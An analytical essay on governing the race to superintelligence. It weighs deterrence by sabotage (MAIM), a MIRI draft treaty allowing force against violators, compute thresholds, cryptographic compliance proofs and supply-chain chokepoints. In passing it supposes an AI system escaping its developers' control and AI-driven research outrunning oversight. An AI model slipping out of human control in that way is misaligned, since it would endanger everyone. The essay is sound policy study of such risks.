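In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that threats of sabotage could prevent a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

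*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning. If only one state had superintelligence, it might invent weapons fast enough to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger even its allies. Rivals could not rely on promises of good behaviour, so they would disrupt the project before it succeeded. If every state expects its project to be disrupted, none has much reason to start one.

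The threats escalate from espionage to covert sabotage that degrades training runs, then to open cyberattacks, and finally to physical attacks on data centres, and each step is also a warning that the next may follow.

Under MAIM, states threaten to act before the danger arrives, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think it can work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged it. Such sabotage may be enough to slow a race, but it enforces rules poorly, because a developer whose training run failed might blame its hardware, and other developers would not learn that anyone had punished a violation.

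In its simplest form, MAIM needs no treaty, and states act when they feel threatened. It is meant mainly to deter AI research carried out entirely by AI systems. Hendrycks and Khoja regard verification and enforceable agreements as a more stable later stage.

### Who may use force under the MIRI draft?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that provides for the use of force. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the example threshold used so far. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and owners must keep clusters larger than the equivalent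 of 16 H100s in monitored facilities.

An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, decides by consensus. If it finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, and military attacks on AI hardware.

The consensus rule, read literally, lets the United States or China block a finding against itself. Either can also block a challenge inspection on its own territory, because the Council must approve each one. But Article XII lets any party take Protective Actions without a prior finding if there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. The target can be a party, a country outside the agreement or a private group.

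The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the party must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its target and the conditions for stopping, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise misuse, though here too the United States and China could each protect themselves.

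A state can't escape enforcement by withdrawing from the agreement, as North Korea tried to do with the NPT. It must give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it remains open to attack afterwards if it works on superintelligence.

The draft's definitions make intent easy to establish, though they don't specify what makes evidence credible. Any unauthorised AI development that exceeds the training limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence. This would avoid the long arguments over intentions that slowed the nuclear cases, but it would also cover trivial offences. Someone with 16 H100s, a cluster small enough to need no monitoring, would pass 10²² FLOP in about 18 days at 40% of peak speed. Without approval for that run, the owner would legally be presumed to be building superintelligence. Proportionality should rule out an air strike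 here, but the state considering the strike would be the first to judge whether it was proportionate.

The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and lawyers dispute how early a state may act against an attack it expects. The promise not to retaliate binds only the parties, so a country that never joined could treat a strike as an act of war.

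Scher and colleagues reply that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it thinks its survival requires, and that stating the threat openly makes it clearer and lets the treaty limit it. They accept that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

### Time, location and reach

Barnett and Scher, who co-wrote the draft, had examined deterrence by sabotage six months earlier in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They were unsure whether it would be stable and rated its risk of war as high. They argued that states would need clear red lines, good information about each other's projects, and the ability and will to sabotage them. Above all, states would have to detect and stop a dangerous project faster than a rival could complete it.

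How much time they would have depends on the size of the hidden cluster. These figures assume 40% of peak speed.

| Hidden cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | Almost 10 months |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 29 days |

A cluster of 10,000 chips could exceed the limit within the five days that the draft gives an accused state to explain itself. But exceeding the limit would not by itself create a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the limit allows. Setting the limit this low gives other states time to respond to a violation before it leads to a dangerous model.

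Better algorithms would shorten that time. According to a study that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, 10,000 chips could achieve in about a month what would take them almost ten months today. This is one reason the draft restricts research as well as computation.

The attacker also has to find the cluster, using the same satellites, sales records and informants as any search for undeclared chips, and then be able to reach it. Hendrycks and Khoja think leading AI projects are easy targets, because their data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily and most laboratories have lax security. That fairly describes a big company's main site, but a secret cluster of 10,000 chips would be much easier to bury.

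Sabotage may also stop working after the first few attempts. Barnett and Scher point out that each side will fix the weaknesses its rival has used, and eventually none may be left. They add that relying on sabotage requires security strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough to let rival governments in.

### When would the threat deter?

Researchers at RAND objected that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having it destroyed, so it has little to lose by trying. Iklé made the same objection to measures that only restore the earlier balance.

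A simple calculation shows when sabotage would do more than that. Let g be the value of a successful violation, c the cost of attempting it, and d the chance that an attack stops it. Let D be the value of whatever else the attack destroys, such as data centres that also do ordinary work. Finally, let r be the chance that a state suffers the same attack even though it complied. Violating is worth (1 − d)g − c − dD, and complying is worth −rD. The threat deters if

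d > (g − c + rD) / (g + D).

With g = 10 and c = 1, the results are as follows.

| Other losses from the attack (D) | Chance that a compliant state is attacked (r) | Chance of stopping a violation needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 90% |
| 5 | 0 | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% |
| 5 | 50% | 77% |

A threat to destroy more than the forbidden project can deter even if it is less likely to be carried out. But a larger attack is more likely to start a war, so the violator has more reason to doubt that anyone would launch it. The figures also depend heavily on how much leaders value superintelligence. If they thought it was worth 100 times the cost of trying, the figures in the first two rows would rise to 99% and 94%.

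The last two rows show why a state that threatens force must also reliably spare those who comply. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a government might reasonably doubt that complying would protect it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the RAND objection differently, arguing that even a state that can't be deterred would have to spend money protecting its project, which leaves less for research. They add that threats aimed at the riskiest methods might push it towards safer ones. Both effects are plausible, but they would slow a violation rather than enforce a ban.

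### A proof as reassurance or pretext

A valid compliance proof could lower r, because a government that would otherwise strike on suspicion could check that the runs on a rival's registered chips had obeyed the rule. The proof would not reassure a government that mainly feared a hidden cluster.

Verification would also make an attack easier to plan. The MIRI draft concentrates chips in monitored facilities and requires its technical body to pass all its information, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so those two governments would have a nearly complete list of targets. A state that feared an attack would have a reason to leave some of its chips off the register, which would make the proofs less reassuring.

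A government that wanted to damage a rival's AI industry could call a single failed proof credible evidence and use it as a pretext for an attack, even though such a failure would usually be a false alarm. An agreement could make this harder by stating that a failed proof never justifies force on its own. The attacker might have to show that a second, independent check had also failed and that the accused state had refused an inspection. The exception for emergencies would remain a weak point, because the state claiming an emergency would decide whether there was one.

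### Objections from RAND and the replies

The RAND researcher Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from early 2026, that the threat behind MAIM isn't credible. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to halt a country's whole AI industry. The objection is weaker against an agreement that leaves most AI work legal, because stopping one forbidden run might require hitting only one site.

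The two sides give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening them, so that nobody is tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. States would have no option between doing nothing and bombing. Barnett and Scher suggest that states could agree not to put data centres in bunkers or on submarines.

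A state could also misjudge its rival's progress. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that MAIM depends on states observing each other's progress, which is harder than its proponents acknowledge. Mazarr and two colleagues had warned that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race towards superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. That is true, but it doesn't show that threats of sabotage would reduce the danger. They argue more convincingly that the threats would give states a reason to accept verification.

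They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is weak, because everyone would notice a blackout, whereas a laboratory could hand its research to AI systems without outsiders knowing. A compute threshold would give states a clearer line, though compute is only a rough measure of danger.

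Action might also come too late. David Abecassis, another author of the MIRI draft, has argued that AI systems doing their own research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months or years according to most projections. Mazarr expects an even slower and more uneven process in which no single step gives one country absolute dominance. If he is right, no single violation would be worth a war, and sanctions would have time to work. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, which is incompatible with Article XII of the MIRI draft.

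### Escalation between nuclear powers

The MIRI draft's examples of force are the bombing of Iraq in 1998, a cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. The lower steps of the escalation ladder have been used more widely, and Barnett and Scher also cite American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme. They consider destroying data centres a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China.

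Escalation to nuclear war isn't inevitable. India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days in May 2025 and then stopped. But each government could tell its public that it had made its point and return to roughly its earlier position. A state that had lost the data centres it considered essential to its survival would find that harder.

Barnett and Scher suggest avoiding large jumps between one response and the next, keeping emergency lines open, and showing in advance that any attack would hit only data centres. These steps would lower the risk of misunderstanding, but they would not help if the two governments understood each other perfectly and both preferred fighting to giving way.

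### Is this decentralized enforcement?

In a formal sense, states can enforce an agreement one by one, because none needs another's permission to act. This is equivalent to a quorum of one among key holders. It prevents any state from vetoing enforcement, but it also lets a single government start an attack by mistake.

Suppose each of five states has a 30% chance of acting against a real violation, and a 2% chance each year of wrongly attacking a compliant state. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts against the violation is 83%, compared with 30% for a single enforcer. But the chance of at least one mistaken attack over ten years also rises, from 18% with one enforcer to 64% with five. Mistaken sanctions are expensive but reversible, unlike the destruction of a data centre and the deaths of the people in it.

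Very few states could enforce an agreement this way against a major power. Only China and perhaps Russia could credibly threaten American data centres with a physical attack, and only the United States and perhaps Russia could threaten China's. More countries could carry out cyber sabotage, but most would fear the response. Many more states could attack a small country without a powerful ally. The MIRI draft gives every party the same right to use force, but only the United States and China get all the evidence and a seat on the body that reviews the attack. A smaller state that attacked would have to justify itself to them, while either of them could veto a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

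## Does the power to punish stay as centralized as under conventional inspection?

Few states could punish a major power by force, and under conventional inspection only the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto, can make sanctions compulsory. With cryptographic checks, any government that received a proof could judge it and respond without waiting for the IAEA's Board or the Council. Whether this would spread the power to punish, as well as the power to judge, depends on which states can impose penalties that seriously harm the violator.

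### Watching a hub and denying access to it

Networks of money, data and goods tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub that others already use. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that a state with authority over a hub can gain two powers. It can read what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could watch every inmate. It can also keep others from using the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. To use either power, the state needs legal or physical control of the hub and domestic laws that let it give the necessary orders.

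Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they did not want to depend on a system owned by one New York bank. They put its headquarters near Brussels to keep it out of the rivalry between New York and London. By 2016 about 11,000 financial institutions used it. SWIFT refused to open its records to governments in the 1990s, but after the attacks of September 2001 the US Treasury demanded them. SWIFT could not easily resist because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia. In March 2012 the EU, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks.

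American agencies collected foreigners' data from American technology companies, but the US government had few legal means of making those companies cut off other countries. It also believed that an open internet served American interests. That restraint has weakened since Farrell and Newman wrote, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models showed.

### What a compliance proof hides and what it reveals

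A privacy-preserving check can limit what an inspector learns about a developer to a yes or a no. That answer is almost useless to a spy, but it is what a government needs to know before it cuts somebody off. The check therefore removes most of the panopticon effect but keeps the information that helps a government decide whom to penalize.

Verification can also give governments new information. In David Dalrymple's original idea for flexHEGs, chips with a built-in guarantee processor, no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, gave this up for early devices because nobody could trust such new hardware without occasional physical inspections, and inspectors need a register of owners and locations. A government would then know more about where a rival's chips were, though less about what they were computing.

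The chokepoints would remain, since even a fully compliant developer has to buy its chips from someone. A verification scheme could even create a new one. A verifier accepts a chip's attestation only if the manufacturer has certified the key that signed it. Nvidia already runs an online service that checks whether its chips' certificates are still valid. If the US government made Nvidia revoke the certificates of one country's chips, the chips would keep computing, but their owners could no longer prove anything with them. An agreement that treated a missing proof as a violation would then put those owners in breach. To prevent this, the parties would need certificates that no single government could revoke.

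### Who controls the supply of chips and computing power

Fishman, a former American sanctions official, argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint, and that leading the market isn't enough. Several parts of the AI supply chain come close to meeting that condition.

| Part of the supply chain | Concentration | Governments with direct jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
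| Chip design | Nvidia has more than 85% of the market for AI chips | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates their packaging | Taiwan |
| Lithography | ASML alone makes the most advanced (EUV) machines | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 62%, Micron 21%, Samsung 17% | South Korea for SK Hynix and Samsung, United States for Micron |
| Cloud computing | Amazon 30%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | United States |

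Fishman gives the figure for design, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe fabrication and lithography. The shares for memory and cloud computing are estimates for the second quarter of 2025 by the market researchers Counterpoint and Synergy. Market shares will have changed since then, but the same governments still have jurisdiction over the companies. Company shares understate American control of design, because Nvidia's main rivals outside China, such as AMD and Google, are also American.

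A leading AI chip needs a designer, a factory, lithography machines and memory. A government that controls the only source of one of these can cut off a violator on its own. Where suppliers can replace one another, all of them have to refuse, so cutting off memory would take both South Korea and the United States. In principle, at least three governments (the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands) could each block a violator's access to new leading chips. The power to deny chips is therefore less centralized than the power to impose UN sanctions, which requires nine Security Council votes and no veto.

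The United States can often decide how the others use their position, because its export law covers many foreign products made with American technology. That law led TSMC to stop supplying the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, and it has restricted sales of South Korean memory to China since December 2024. American control is weaker over cloud computing, because Chinese providers can serve customers whom American ones turn away.

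China has its own chokepoint because, according to Fishman, it refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths. In Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell and Newman argue that the United States is now learning what it is like to face such pressure. Two powers that can hurt each other's industries can deter each other from punishing violations as well as from cheating.

### Would verification leave coercive power unchanged?

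One view is that better checks do not change who can coerce whom, because coercion depends on markets, law and arms. Aarne and Petrie support part of this view, because the owner of a chip that only verifies can refuse to provide a proof. Petrie and colleagues write that such hardware "would not give states any coercive power that they did not already have".

The later history of SWIFT is good evidence for this view. Farrell and Newman judge that neither the EU nor the United States could easily have cut off Iran's banks alone in 2012. The EU was unlikely to act without American pressure because its decision-making was fragmented, and the United States might have struggled against European opposition because SWIFT was based mainly in Europe. In 2018 the United States left the Iran agreement, although inspectors had found Iran compliant, and threatened SWIFT again. This time the EU objected,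 but SWIFT still disconnected important Iranian banks, saying it did so to protect the stability of the financial system. In 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up a payment channel for trade with Iran, which completed one transaction before closing in 2023. The facts about Iran's compliance were public throughout, but they did not affect who could cut off its banks.

But a government's power to punish can become easier to use even if it stays the same legally. Aarne and Petrie concede that their devices could make some reporting requirements easier to impose, because the means of checking claims would already exist. Better information can also make penalties narrower and so less harmful to the government that imposes them, which may lead it to punish more often. If Anthropic had been able to tell foreign users from American ones quickly in June 2026, far fewer American customers would have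 lost access to its models, and the government would have had less reason to withdraw its order.

### Would evidence that many can check spread the power?

In the dispute over North Korea in the early 1990s, the evidence included American satellite photographs that other governments could not take themselves. A state with the best intelligence could choose what to reveal and whom to accuse. If operators published zero-knowledge proofs instead, any government with competent cryptographers could check them, and the accuser would no longer control the evidence.

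Open evidence would help accused states most. They could answer an allegation about a registered run with a proof, so other governments would not have to choose between their word and the accuser's. If every operator's results were public, selective accusation would also become more awkward, because a government that accused a rival of missing a deadline would have to explain why it had ignored an ally that missed the same one.

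Openness makes it politically harder to treat cases unequally, but a powerful government may decide to do so anyway. In 2004 the IAEA's Board learned of South Korea's undeclared experiments and did not report the country, although it had reported Romania for less plutonium. The inconsistency was public, and Iran complained about it, but the Board did not change its decision.

The accuser also keeps its advantage in cases the proofs don't cover. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for hidden chips and attempts to get around the system, and to report their findings to an international body. The United States and China would have far more to report than most other members. Once proofs had settled the disputes over registered chips, a larger share of the remaining accusations would rest on secret evidence from a few governments.

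Even for registered chips, fewer governments might check the proofs than the mathematics allows. Farrell and Newman describe how the internet became centralized, although engineers had designed it without a centre so that data could route around any blockage, and many people had concluded that no government could control it. About 300 cables carry 97% of the traffic between continents, and a handful of American companies handle a huge share of the world's data. Verification could become centralized for the same reasons, cost and convenience. A small country might accept the results of an American or Chinese checking service because running its own would be expensive.

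Much would also depend on who builds the hardware. If two rival blocs each supplied a security processor for the same device, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, countries outside the blocs could trust the device as long as they trusted the blocs not to collude. This requires less trust than relying on one superpower, but those countries would still depend on the two blocs.

### Could hardware that verifies later enforce?

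Some worry that verification would instead centralize power, because the same hardware could later enforce rules. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues warned that badly designed compute governance could threaten privacy and concentrate power. They recommended excluding small-scale computing, adding procedural safeguards to the controls, and regularly reviewing which hardware to control.

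Adding enforcement to a chip that already does verification can take little technical work. Petrie and colleagues write that a chip that can check a claim from records it holds can probably also enforce a rule about that claim. For example, a processor that can certify that a run stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP already has the count it would need to stop the run at that number. A firmware change might be enough to make it do so.

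Some designs would give an authority a regular opportunity to make the change. Petrie and colleagues suggest that, to keep devices secure, the guarantee processor could be required to install new firmware every three months or so, and to block the chip if the owner didn't comply. Whoever signs the updates could then add a restriction to the next one. Dalrymple's original plan would have limited what later rules could contain, for example by forbidding a rule that made chips report to an authority. Petrie and colleagues think early devices probably can't do this. Engineers would have to define terms such as "back door" and "kill switch" in a formal language, and write permanent firmware that applies the definitions without a mistake. The governments that set the rules also might not want to limit what they could add later.

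SWIFT is a precedent for such a change of purpose. Its founders wanted a faster replacement for the telegram. Governments began reading its records 28 years later, and 11 years after that they used SWIFT to exclude a country's banks. Nvidia moved much faster, from defending optional software in 2025 to requiring some foreign customers to use tracking software in December 2026. Petrie and colleagues themselves sketch a future in which companies adopt verification hardware for security, governments then make it compulsory for some uses, and an international body later takes over.

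These cases show only that the change can happen. American surveillance of the internet went on for years without leading to a general power to disconnect countries, mainly because of American law and interests. The risk also depends on the hardware. A sensor clamped to a power cable, like the one Kimpson tested, can measure a chip's current but cannot interrupt it. A chip without forced updates is also safer from later restrictions, and Petrie and colleagues think leaving them out is probably the best way to preserve the spirit of the original plan. If the chip's owner kept running old firmware with known flaws, the verifier could refuse its proofs. The owner would lose credibility but could still use the chip.

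Physical arrangements can create an off-switch even if the chips have none. Koopmanschap and Barten see an advantage in gathering AI chips in monitored facilities, because the operator could cut the power to a whole building from one point. The host government could order the operator to do so, but foreign inspectors could not unless the host government agreed. Gathering chips in a few places therefore strengthens each state against its own companies more than it strengthens states against one another.

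### Five ways to punish compared

The arrangements differ most in who can start a penalty.

| Arrangement | Who can start a penalty | Who can block it | Who carries it out | Who is immune in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional inspection | A majority of the IAEA Board, by making a finding | Any permanent member of the Security Council, for UN penalties | Governments | The permanent members and states they protect |
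| Verification-only hardware | Any government that sees a failed or missing proof | Nobody, but each government can decline to take part | Governments, through sanctions or by ceasing to comply | Powers that others can't afford to punish, and operators of hidden chips |
| Cloud suspension | The provider, or a government with authority over it | That government or a court | The provider | Developers with their own data centres, and customers of providers that another state protects |
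| Quorum-controlled chips | Enough key holders to prevent a licence renewal | Enough key holders to renew it | The chip | Key holders with enough allies, and states that make unrestricted chips |
| Coalition sanctions | Any willing group of governments | Nobody formally, but outsiders can weaken them by trading with the violator | Governments, banks and exporters | Mostly the United States and China |

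Unlike the other methods, verification-only hardware produces evidence but no penalty. To act on a failed proof, a government has to use one of those other methods, with the immunities that come with it. The hardware makes it easier to start a penalty but doesn't change who can carry it out.

The first row also makes the old system look more centralized than it was. Much of the power to punish already lay outside the Security Council, with the governments that controlled what Iran needed. The Council's sanctions on Iran were the only ones that bound every UN member, but it was the EU and the United States that got Iranian banks excluded from SWIFT.

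### A company under a national regulator

Within one country, verification lets the state use its existing powers against violations that a regulator would otherwise miss. In exchange, the regulator sees less of the company's data and code. A company that complied would also gain a defence, because it could show a court a proof that the regulator could not easily dispute.

The power to impose penalties could become less centralized for companies that operate in several markets. A European regulator that now depends on an American developer's own figures could check the same proof as its American counterpart and impose a fine under European law. The US government could protest but not veto the fine. It might threaten tariffs, however, so European regulators would not be completely independent.

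Chips with enforcement functions would centralize power much more. A company can usually challenge a fine in court before it pays. But if its government declined to renew an operating licence, the chips would stop and the company would have to sue while losing money every day. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that licences for individual devices would give a government substantially more power over users, which it could abuse. Power would shift from courts to officials within a state that alone could already punish.

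A cruder mechanism would give officials less discretion. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that work only within a certain distance of an authorised server. The server's owner could decide where chips may run but could not single out one company's chips in an area. Officials who wanted to stop one developer would have to stop its neighbours too, and the neighbours would complain. This protection would be weak for a developer with a large data centre in a remote place. Aarne and Petrie also want to confine any enforcement functions to specialised AI chips and keep them out of people's own phones and computers. Sastry and colleagues give similar advice.

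A legislature could avoid this danger and keep most of the benefit of verification by requiring chips that report workloads but don't refuse to run them, and by leaving penalties to regulators and courts. It would also have to resist requiring chips to refuse workloads later, if a scandal made that popular.

### States facing each other

Between states, cryptographic verification would probably make judgement less centralized, but a few states would still hold the power to punish, though not quite the same ones. The powers that won the Second World War hold the veto in the Security Council. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea control AI chips, and China can retaliate by restricting rare earths. Russia could protect Syria by vetoing sanctions, but it controls none of the companies in the table of suppliers, so it could not stop an American cloud provider or a Taiwanese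 factory from refusing a customer. Britain and France would also have less say than they have in the Council, while Taiwan, which has no seat at the United Nations, would have more.

A middle-sized country without its own chip industry could be worse off than under conventional inspection. If the United States accuses it in the Security Council, it can hope for a Russian or Chinese veto. If the penalty is a refusal to sell it chips or rent it computing power, it may have no one to appeal to. An open proof of compliance would help because it would give other suppliers less reason to join the boycott, but it would not help much if all the suppliers answered to Washington.

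The United States and China would remain the hardest states to punish. Each could see a failed proof from the other and respond without anyone's permission. The United States could respond more forcefully because its position in chips and cloud computing is stronger. But if chipmaking becomes less concentrated, as Ansari expects, the supply chain may no longer be a strong means of punishment by the time verification hardware is widely used.

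Enforcement functions would centralize power over companies but could spread it among states. Aarne and Petrie consider giving each bloc the means to disable much of the others' AI computing, through licences that need several blocs' approval. They don't expect the blocs to use this power regularly. It is meant to give a state that has fallen behind the bargaining power to persuade the leader to slow down or share technology. This is the only arrangement discussed here that would give a weaker state direct leverage over the leading AI power.

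The leading country would have to agree to this, however. The United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, so it would be exposing far more to shutdown than it could shut down in return. It might accept if it feared an uncontrolled race more than it valued its lead. So far, American export policy has instead moved towards tracking that reports only to the US government.
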